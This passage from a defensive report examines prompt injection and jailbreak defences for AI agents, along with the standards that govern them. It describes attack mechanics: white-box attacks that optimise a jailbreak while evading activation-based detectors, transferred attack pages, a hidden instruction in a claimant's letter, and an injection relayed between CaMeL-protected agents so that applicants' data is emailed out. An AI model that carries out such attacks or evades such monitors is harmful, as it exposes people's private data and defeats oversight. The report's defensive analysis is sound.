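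Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The success rate of the unadapted attacks fell to zero, but the false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for agents using only screenshots, and from 1.1% to 76.7% for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. Staff would probably switch off a tool that interrupted them so often. The retrained detector was also tested on the kind of page it had trained on, so the result does not show whether it would withstand a new search for attacks that evade it.

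DeAction has a similar drawback. It raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with agents that receive the list of buttons, but in only five of 60 with agents that don't.

An attacker may not need access to the office's own agent to adapt a page. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues took pages that had worked against an agent built on one model and tried them on agents that had the same defences but used two other models. The pages succeeded more than 80% of the time in every combination. Replacing the model behind a weak defence would therefore have helped very little.

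### Training a model to treat two prompts alike

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, report better results. Their method changes the model itself. It uses pairs of prompts, one clean and one that contains the same request with an injection added or, for jailbreaks, in a deceptive disguise. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

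L(θ) = E[ Σ ‖h_θ(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖² ]

where h stands for the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and h₀ comes from a copy of the model before this training. The sum covers every layer of the network, but only the last few tokens before the model begins to answer. These are usually about six formatting markers, which are identical in both prompts. If the activations match there, the model should start its answer as if it had received the clean prompt.

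For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained other copies to reproduce the original model's written answer to the clean prompt. They then trained a new attacker model by reinforcement learning against each defended model. The table gives success rates before and after activation training:

| Model | Fixed injections | Injections by a trained attacker | Jailbreaks by a trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
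| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% → 0.7% | 96.3% → 59.3% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% → 0.2% | 100% → 63.0% | 100% → 14% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% → 39.3% | 100% → 37.0% | 94% → 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% → 34.2% | 90.9% → 49.5% | 97% → 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% → 2.0% | 100% → at least 96% | 88% → 33% |

The columns measure success differently. The first column averages single attempts, while the trained attackers had eight attempts per injection case and up to 40 per jailbreak request. Extra attempts alone cannot explain the gap. If each attempt on Qwen3-8B independently had a 0.7% chance of success, eight attempts would succeed in about 5% of cases, rather than the observed 59.3%.

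Fixed tests were also a poor guide to which defence to choose. On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections succeeded 0.7% of the time against activation training and 2.5% against answer training, but the trained attacker succeeded 59.3% and 94.4% of the time. On GPT-OSS-20B, answer training did better than activation training on fixed injections (27.6% compared with 39.3%) but worse against the trained attacker (57.4% compared with 37.0%).

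The jailbreak results are among the best for any defence under an adaptive test, but the injection results are much weaker. This may be because Shah and colleagues train the model to treat a disguised harmful request like the plain version, which it already refuses. When a planted instruction asks for something normal, the model has no existing refusal to rely on. The benefits office is mainly concerned about injection, so the weaker results matter more to it.

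The defence made models somewhat less capable. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen3-8B fell from 80.3% to 76.8% after training against injections, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 83.1% to 74.9%. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on simple classification tasks without an attack also fell, from 88.8% to 72.1%. An office might accept Qwen3-8B's loss but would have reason to hesitate over GPT-OSS-20B's.

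A stronger attacker could probably do better than these figures. On GPT-OSS-20B, the trained attacker succeeded less often with eight attempts than the fixed injections did on average with one, so it had clearly not found the best attacks available. It was also a small model (1.5 billion parameters), trained only to make the target begin its reply with a particular word. Shah and colleagues did not test agents that use tools, and they note that an attacker with white-box access might evade the defence. OpenAI also trained its models against attacks, using GPT-Red and far more computation.

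### Detectors that read a model's activations

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and monitor its activations for signs of a jailbreak. HiddenDetect, for example, computes how closely the activations in certain layers resemble those that accompany a refusal, and blocks the prompt if the resemblance exceeds a threshold.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested such detectors against an attacker with white-box access to both the model and the detector. The attack minimises two quantities at once:

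(1 − λ) · L_jailbreak + λ · L_evasion

The first term is small when the model is likely to begin a compliant answer, and the second, L_evasion, is small when the detector registers little sign of an attack. The number λ sets the balance between them. For HiddenDetect, L_evasion is the resemblance the detector measures. Against this attack, HiddenDetect's detection rate fell to almost zero. On Vicuna-7B, an older open model, 90% of attacks both produced a harmful answer and escaped detection.

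Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built their own detector, which compares each prompt with a collection of harmless ones at every layer of the model. It records which harmless prompts are closest and how this changes from layer to layer, so an attacker has to imitate a whole sequence of measurements rather than just one. They report that it still detected 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna-7B.

That would be a large improvement, but the defence's developers also designed the attack on it, as was the case for the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. If each prompt independently had a 15% chance of escaping detection, an attacker who sent ten prompts would get at least one through about 80% of the time.

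### The NIST proof

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no set of safeguards can withstand every attack. Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, developed the proof by extending the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

The paper, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts from these definitions:

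- Γ is the set of all prompts that a policy deems unacceptable and blocks.
- C(T, p) is a checker. It returns 1 only if T is a true statement and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify.

The main theorem assumes that prompts can have any length, that computing power is unlimited and that the system reaches every decision by computation. Γ is then infinite, because anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt by adding harmless text. The theorem states that for every checker there is a true statement T, concerning a prompt in Γ, that the checker cannot verify with any proof:

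C(T, p) ≠ 1 for all p

The proof follows a method that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. For a prompt x in Γ and a number n, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T is true for infinitely many prompts.

Suppose the checker could verify T for a prompt in Γ. Someone could write a program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a pair, and outputs that prompt. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down, or about 20 bits if n is a million. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits, the whole program is about 10,020 bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This contradiction means the checker can never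 verify T.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that does not follow from the theorem. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that would output it. By definition, the policy blocks every prompt in Γ. The theorem would also hold for a policy that blocked all prompts, and no attack could get past that policy, though the system would be useless.

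Vassilev also gives a version of the argument for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle someone could check each one in advance, but he points out that all the resources on Earth would not be enough to do so. This is a good reason to expect testers to miss some attacks, but it is a practical limit that doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

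Even a valid proof that a successful attack always exists would not show how hard that attack is to find. An attacker can always discover a 128-bit encryption key by trying every possibility, but people rely on such keys because the search would take far too long. NIST acknowledges in its announcement that the proof gives attackers no recipe and leaves room to harden systems until finding a new attack takes more resources than attackers have. Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to safeguards and preparations to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds.

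This advice is sensible, but the support for it comes from experiments such as those of Nasr and colleagues rather than from the theorem. An official would be misreading the evidence by rejecting all language models in the belief that NIST has proved them insecure, or by accepting a filter because it passed a fixed test.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that checks each program before an agent runs it. The paper shows that no such guardrail can block every dangerous program and allow all others, if "dangerous" refers to what a program does. For example, a program might perform a long calculation and delete all files if the calculation ever finishes. To classify this program correctly, the guardrail would have to determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

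A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones. For example, the office could let its agent run only ten commands that engineers have examined in advance. The agent would lose some useful abilities, but nobody would have to judge an unfamiliar program, and the restriction would hold even if an attacker fooled the model.

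## Can a system be safe when the model inside it can be fooled?

Limiting an agent to permitted commands resembles how security staff began to handle ordinary malware about a decade ago. According to an SC Media article by an author at the security company Sophos, they stopped trying to keep every malicious program out, assumed that some would get in, and concentrated on limiting what an intruder could reach. An agent's designer likewise assumes that an attacker can choose the model's next output, then restricts the surrounding software until the worst result is tolerable.

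### Least privilege and default denial

Least privilege means giving a program only the rights it needs for its task. The benefits agent described earlier could open anyone's case file because it used the office's account. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise companies to limit each search to records the agent's user may see. This stops someone from manipulating a chatbot into showing them files they could not open themselves.

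This safeguard would not stop the landlord's letter if the caseworker using the agent is allowed to open every file. The office would have to tie the agent's rights to the task, so that it can open only the file for the claim it is working on. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. Even an agent confined to one file can do harm. If it can update bank details, a forged letter in the claimant's name could redirect the claimant's payments.

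The office can also keep passwords away from the model. In one design that SC Media describes, the agent writes a request and a separate program adds the password. An injection then cannot make the model reveal a password it has never received. But if the agent chooses the web address, an injection can still make it send the request, password included, to the attacker's server. In a stricter design, the agent chooses only a tool and its parameters, and the separate program builds the whole request.

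Under default denial, software between the model and its tools refuses every call unless a rule permits it. The AWS and SANS specialists consider this the most critical design pattern for agent security. It can stop an agent from running a downloaded program or emailing a stranger, even if nobody foresaw the attack. But it doesn't stop a permitted call with harmful contents. For example, an agent allowed to email any claimant could send one claimant's details to another, who might be the attacker.

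### At most two of three powers

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these powers in a session:

- processing untrusted input
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- changing things or communicating externally.

The rule extends Willison's three conditions for data theft to attacks that delete files or spend money. Meta says that an agent that needs all three powers should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions.

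The benefits office would have to refuse letters from claimants to give up the first power and work without case files to give up the second, so the realistic choice is to restrict the third. The agent reads letters and files and drafts a reply, and a caseworker decides whether to send it. The hidden paragraph can then no longer make the agent email a file to a stranger unless a caseworker approves it.

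It can still make the agent report that the rent in the letter matches the claim when it doesn't. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome that the rule does not cover. In a benefits office, a false report may be all a dishonest claimant needs. The rule also applies within a session, but a planted note can persist into later ones. Unless the office also treats the agent's saved notes as untrusted input, an attack could begin in a session with one pair of powers and finish in a session with another.

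### Whether people notice a bad action

These designs often rely on a person to approve whatever the rules do not settle. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use a programming agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a second reviewer also caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and their mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's, about 75% of the commands would still get past both.

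The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so staff responsible for real case files may be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automated alternative. But the problem also appears outside the experiment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves everything in the script.

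Asking people to make fewer but larger decisions may help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject many of those plans over quality rather than safety, so the figures show that people engage with plans but not that they would spot an attack.

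Anthropic's automated alternative, a classifier that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. But the classifier is also a learned model, which an attacker can study. When the safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

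### CaMeL step by step

Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent cannot depart from it afterwards. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, holds the agent to its plan with two language models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how the design builds on his earlier proposal to use separate models for planning and for reading untrusted text.

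Suppose a caseworker asks the agent to find the landlord's email address in a letter and send him a confirmation.

1. The planning model receives the caseworker's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program that reads the letter, extracts an address and sends an email.
2. The interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a second model, which reads the letter but has no tools.
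3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address comes from the letter, so it inherits the letter's untrusted label.
4. Before each tool call, code written in advance checks the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call. A rule might allow email only to addresses in the office's records and require a caseworker's approval for any other.

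The planning model never receives the letter, so the hidden paragraph cannot add a step to the program. But that paragraph can make the second model return the attacker's address, and without the labels and rules, the program would send the confirmation there. Willison acknowledges this as a flaw in his original proposal.

Labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco has sent a message too. If a draft reply draws on both messages, only people who may read both may read the draft:

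{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore refuses to send the draft to Marco unless Alex approves, without having to judge what the text means.

CaMeL does not ensure that the extracted information is true. If a letter contains a false rent figure, the program will copy it into the case file if the rules permit that step. A program may also choose between actions, for example by approving the claim if the letter confirms the rent and rejecting it otherwise. An attacker can then influence which action the program takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and does not count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, because the attacker has only selected among actions already in the plan.

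The rules have gaps of their own. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out that CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it cannot naturally enforce a requirement that something must happen later, such as closing an incident ticket. Their extension examines the whole program before it runs. One of its rules is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

Here AG means "at every point on every path the program could take", and "tainted" means a value derives from an untrusted source. The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount an outsider could have influenced. The extension does not work out how many times a loop will run, so it may reject some safe programs.

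### Passing an injection between protected agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the database. Neither of the first two agents changed its plan, but the coordinator pasted the summary, with the planted instruction in it, into its message to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

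Their remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and for data, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a version of the AgentDojo injection tests in which several agents share the work, with 949 attacks per model and no rules on individual tool calls:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With separate channels too |
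|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This test uses fixed attacks, so the zero for GPT-5.5 without CaMeL does not show that the model is secure. The zeros in the last column deserve more confidence because CaMeL's design keeps the attacker's text from the model that plans, however it is worded. An attacker would have to exploit a mistake in the interpreter or achieve their goal with the steps already in the plan.

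### The cost in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (about 30%), compared with 59 for the competing design. A rival's adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best, but the gap suggests that CaMeL's usefulness depends heavily on how well an organisation sets it up.

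CaMeL's effect on task completion also depends on the model. On a benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separate channels lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest models.

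One difficulty is that CaMeL's planning model has to write code for information it cannot see. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL's planner needs a full description of the format in advance. Requests such as "do whatever this letter asks" are harder still, because the steps depend on what the letter says. Willison also worries about the work of writing and maintaining the rules. Strict rules send more cases to a person for approval, and people who approve many requests stop reading them.

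CaMeL should take less work for a public body whose tasks are repetitive, because engineers can describe the body's tools once and many claims need the same few steps. If the steps never vary, though, a programmer could write them, and the office could use a language model only to extract information. That would give much of CaMeL's protection without a planning model.

### Adoption by late 2026

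No widely used product appears to have adopted the full design as its default. The 2026 SC Media article found that no mainstream software for running agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot Agent, used it.

Microsoft has come closest, adding labels and checks before tool calls to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the feature as experimental, and developers have to switch it on. Once on, it also hides untrusted text from the main model by default and has a second model without tools process it. If a developer forgets to label a data source, the software treats it as trusted and public, so an office could leave a security gap without noticing. GitHub's command-line assistant has a similar experimental feature, which Microsoft says does not yet cover all tools.

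Google's Chrome browser borrows part of the idea. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that sees a summary of each proposed action but no raw web content, and vetoes actions that do not serve the user's goal. Chrome also restricts which sites the agent can use and asks for confirmation before steps such as payments. These defenses should make attacks harder, but they do not provide CaMeL's guarantee, because the planning model still reads web pages and a model, rather than fixed code, judges whether an action suits the task.

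### Systems that only predict

Software that reads medical scans or scores claims for fraud has almost no privileges to remove. It takes in an image or a claim and returns a label, and the attacker wants that label to be wrong. Disconnecting a scan reader from email and the internet would not stop a dishonest clinic from submitting an altered scan that the software reads as grounds for an operation. CaMeL would not help either, because its rules control where information goes, not whether a diagnosis is correct.

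An organisation can still limit which actions a model's label triggers automatically. For instance, an insurer could let software approve cheap treatments but require a doctor to confirm that an operation is needed. This caps the loss from each false approval, but not how many there are. The man who defrauded California's unemployment system filed at least 180 claims, so a limit per claim would have reduced his takings without stopping him. Comparing each selfie with those from earlier claims might have exposed him sooner.

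Beyond such limits, the usual protection is a second check. The chance that a forgery passes both checks is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If each check misses 5% of forgeries and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% get past both. But if the second check misses 60% of the forgeries that fool the first, 3% get past both, twelve times as many. An attacker will look for forgeries that exploit a weakness the two checks share.

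A second model often shares the first one's weaknesses, which is why transfer attacks work. With white-box access to both models, an attacker can also search for one change δ that maximises the sum of their losses:

L(f₁(x + δ), y) + L(f₂(x + δ), y)

Using models with different designs and training makes this harder. But if they all receive the same forged file, none provides independent evidence about the real patient or claimant. In the Chinese tax fraud, a second face recognition model would have received the same false video through the same modified phone.

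Independent evidence has to come from a source the attacker does not control. The state could have compared the forged Californian licences with the photographs held by the licensing authority. A car can compare its camera's view with a stored map, which a sticker on a stop sign cannot alter. However, the map will not include signs installed since its last update.

Safety also depends on how a system combines its sensors. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each of two sensors, independently. If a car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker must fool both to hide a real obstacle, which has a 1% chance of success. Creating a false obstacle requires fooling only one, which has a 1 − 0.9², or 19%, chance. If both sensors must agree before the car brakes, these two probabilities swap. Designers therefore have to decide which error is more dangerous.

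### Abstention and human review

A system can also abstain and pass a case to a person. A low probability score is a poor trigger, because classifiers under attack often give their wrong answers high scores. Disagreement between independent sources is a better trigger, but attackers can cause it. If an office normally refers 200 claims a day to its staff, someone who submits 1,000 claims designed to cause disagreement makes the queue six times as long.

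Human review adds the most protection when people and the model have different weaknesses. A doctor will usually diagnose a scan correctly despite changes too small to see, but Mirsky and colleagues showed that a convincing artificial tumour can deceive doctors too. A reviewer who only confirms the model's answer may become as inattentive as the testers who approved dangerous commands. Having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the software's is safer, but it gives up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

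A hospital or insurer could reserve such independent readings for expensive decisions and a random sample of the rest. If doctors read 5% of scans chosen at random, a clinic that submits 50 altered scans has a 92% chance of having at least one checked, but a clinic that submits only one has a 5% chance.

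## What do security standards and laws require, and why do they lag deployment?

Almost no rules yet require a hospital or benefits office to add safeguards like these, or a supplier to show that its model resists attack. Officials and committees have published many documents on AI security, but most are voluntary.

Documents on AI security fall into four kinds, two of which are vocabularies and guidance. A vocabulary, such as NIST's taxonomy of attacks, defines terms, so nobody can breach it. Guidance, such as the new international document ISO/IEC 27090, recommends measures. ISO/IEC 27090 offers about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on a specialist's website.

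A testable standard sets requirements precise enough that an outside assessor can tell when a product fails them. Binding law adds penalties. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains how laws and standards work together in the EU, using the example of an act on the security of hardware and software. The act sets goals for manufacturers, and standards supply the technical detail. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has reviewed and cited, gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators treat the product as lawful unless someone shows otherwise.

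Two European organisations write most of the relevant standards, ETSI for telecommunications and the joint body CEN-CENELEC for most other fields. This was the position at the beginning of December 2026:

| Instrument | Kind | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy of attacks | Vocabulary | January 2024, March 2025, draft of November 2026 | Voluntary, comments due 18 December 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance | October 2026 | Published, voluntary |
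| UK code of practice on AI cyber security | Guidance | January 2025 | Voluntary |
| NIST control overlays for AI | Guidance | Proposed August 2025 | Voluntary |
| NIST IR 8621 on AI incidents | Guidance | 2026 | Workshop report and plans, no deadlines |
| ETSI EN 304 223 on AI security | Standard, only partly testable | December 2025 | Published, voluntary |
| EN 18286 on quality management | Testable standard | July 2026 | Cited by the Commission in October 2026 |
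| prEN 18282 on AI cybersecurity | Intended as a testable standard | Draft of May 2026 | Publication listed for January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law | 2024 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding law | 2024 | Reporting since September 2026, most duties from December 2027 |

### Terms, controls and incidents in the United States

NIST (2019) released its first draft taxonomy of attacks in October 2019 and replaced it in March 2023 with a new draft, which became the January 2024 edition. The next edition came out on 24 March 2025 (National Law Review, *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025). It covers prompt injection and agents, and the OECD notes that it pairs each category of attack with defences and an assessment of their limits.

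On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published the draft of a further edition, SP 2400-102. NIST says it focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately, so that readers can refer to each attack precisely. This could help a buyer, because two suppliers who both claim to resist prompt injection may have tested different attacks. But the document is a taxonomy, so a buyer cannot reject a product for failing it. NIST intends it to inform later standards and practice guides.

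The control overlays are closer to something an assessor could check. An overlay is a selection of security measures from a general catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. US federal agencies must already choose measures for their ordinary computer systems from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five situations, including using a chatbot, adapting a predictive model and running one or several agents. An assessor can check, for example, whether an agency has limited its agent's access rights, but this doesn't establish whether the agent would withstand an attack.

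NIST has also looked at what happens after an attack succeeds. In May 2026, it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and it summarised the results in a report, IR 8621. ExecutiveGov describes the gaps they identified, and most of them would affect the benefits office if a landlord's letter made its agent email a case file to a stranger:

- Ordinary network monitoring would probably record a normal email from the office's own account, because it does not capture what the model read or why it acted.
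- Disconnecting one computer might not stop the agent, which can still reach other services with its credentials. The office would have to revoke those too.
- Investigators might feed the letter to the agent again and see nothing wrong, since the same input can produce different outputs.
- The supplier may hold the records that investigators need. Participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights and a duty to notify customers of incidents.

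The trade publication MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs as evidence and protecting the sensitive information in them. A benefits office that kept a complete log, for example, would be storing a second copy of its claimants' files.

NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, with one part on security incidents and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, but it has set no deadlines. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices, according to the law firm newsletter *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, 2026). The practices cover agents that take significant actions without instructions during training or testing, so they do little to help an office whose agent follows a stranger's instructions.

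### The European duty and its missing standard

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to resist adversarial attacks. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Under Article 15, such systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control

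- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but does not set a maximum success rate for attackers. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The Act's list of attacks doesn't name prompt injection but arguably covers it, as an input designed to cause a mistake.

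A standard is supposed to fill in the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft known as prEN 18282, covers the right topics. It defines both direct and indirect prompt injection and has clauses on adversarial testing, red teaming, and how much knowledge testers should assume an attacker has. But the clause on acceptance criteria fits on one page with parts of several others, so it can hardly set pass marks for every kind of high-risk system. The draft also defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation. A provider who tested only with such inputs would learn little about forged documents, although the draft defines model evasion more broadly.

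The draft also gives providers considerable freedom, since they can replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. According to the introduction, the measures do not guarantee protection against all attacks. The evidence on adaptive attackers supports this caveat, but it also means much will depend on how critically someone reads the justifications.

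The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. On 29 June, the Council approved an amending law that Parliament had backed two weeks earlier (Council of the European Union, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits decisions, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, a delay of 12 months. The reasons given in the new law include the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for assessing conformity (European Union, 2026).

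The new dates still leave little spare time. CEN-CENELEC submitted the cybersecurity draft for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its planned deadline of 27 August 2025. The public in Germany could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's listing, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Publication is now due on 12 January 2027, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed and cited it.

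The Commission cited EN 18286, the standard on quality management, on 14 October 2026, about three months after its adoption on 12 July (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). At the same pace, it would cite the cybersecurity standard in April 2027, between seven and eight months before the first duties apply. Another eight-month delay would push the citation past the start of those duties.

EN 18286 is so far the only harmonised standard under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards compliance, but Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that its presumption of conformity concerns Article 17, on quality management. A provider can therefore show that its procedures are sound but still has no recognised way to show that its system resists attack.

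### What ETSI's standard asks of suppliers and users

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets out 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard partly to the UK government's voluntary code of practice. The government has said it will update the code to match the standard.

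In a standard like this, "shall" marks a requirement that anyone claiming to follow it must meet, while "should" marks a recommendation. Under the standard, developers and the organisations that run AI systems shall give a system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Organisations shall test a system before deploying it and shall log what it does. Developers shall record where they obtained public training data, because they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all.

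Some of the standard's most useful measures, including independent testing and log analysis, are only recommendations. An office could therefore claim to follow the standard even if its staff never checked the logs for the failed commands that can reveal an attacker's early attempts.

One provision of the ETSI standard requires developers and organisations to ensure that their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". It does not specify the attacks, the attacker's budget or an acceptable success rate. It could therefore be read so strictly that no current language model would comply, since attackers have fooled all of them, or so loosely that almost any model with a filter would. An assessor using ETSI's companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, would still have to decide what "withstand" means for a particular system.

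### Nobody has agreed on a pass mark

Progress may be slow partly because researchers have not agreed on a measure of robustness that a standard could use. If a standard required that prompt injections succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass based on OpenAI's own figure but fail based on figures from Yin and colleagues and from Anthropic, who used different attacks.

A usable pass mark has to specify the attacker. As before, let s(a, D) be the probability that attack a succeeds against defence D. The requirement would then be

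max s(a, D) ≤ τ, over all attacks a that cost no more than B

where B is the attacker's budget and τ is the highest success rate that the standard tolerates. Testers can only report the best attack they found, which may fall short of this maximum. Even for a single fixed attack method, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that its success rate is below 0.1%.

Other industries set security standards without certainty that a product will withstand every attack. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing company, rates safes by how long they resist attack with tools. A TL-30 label means that a safe withstood 30 minutes of such attack in testing, though a burglar might still open it faster. A committee setting a standard for machine learning systems could likewise specify an attacker model, a number of queries and a number of attempts, and update the attacker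 model every year.

Researchers have had AutoAttack as a common test for image classifiers for years, but ETSI's standard does not use it, even though the standard covers deep neural networks. So the lack of a measure cannot fully explain why standards lag deployment. Someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable for a benefits office or a car, which is as much a political decision as a technical one.

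### Committees are slower than developers

ISO and IEC began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and published it four years later. In that time, the main concern moved from altered images to jailbreaks and then to agents. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* attributes ISO's slowness to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree. Standards can also be out of date because they rely on older versions of other documents. ETSI's December 2025 standard cites the first edition of NIST's taxonomy, although the second had been out for almost nine months.

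A model's security certificate can quickly become outdated, because even a minor update can make the model less secure. Claude Fable 5.1 was a minor update, but it was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. ETSI's standard recommends retesting only after a "major" update.

Committees sometimes work quickly, however. ETSI (2025) published the forerunner of its standard in April 2025, under three months after the UK code, and had a full European standard by December. NIST has revised its taxonomy about every year and a half since the first edition. These documents define terms or state general principles, which change little from one model to the next. The standard meant to contain objective criteria has taken much longer, which suggests that fast AI development delays standards mainly when committees have to agree on tests.

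The European delay also seems to stem partly from the standards process itself. In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith lists the complexity of the standards, limited resources, the need for consensus in one of the largest European standards committees in memory, and requirements that no existing international work covered. None of these depends directly on how often developers release models.

### Certification suits flaws that a patch can remove

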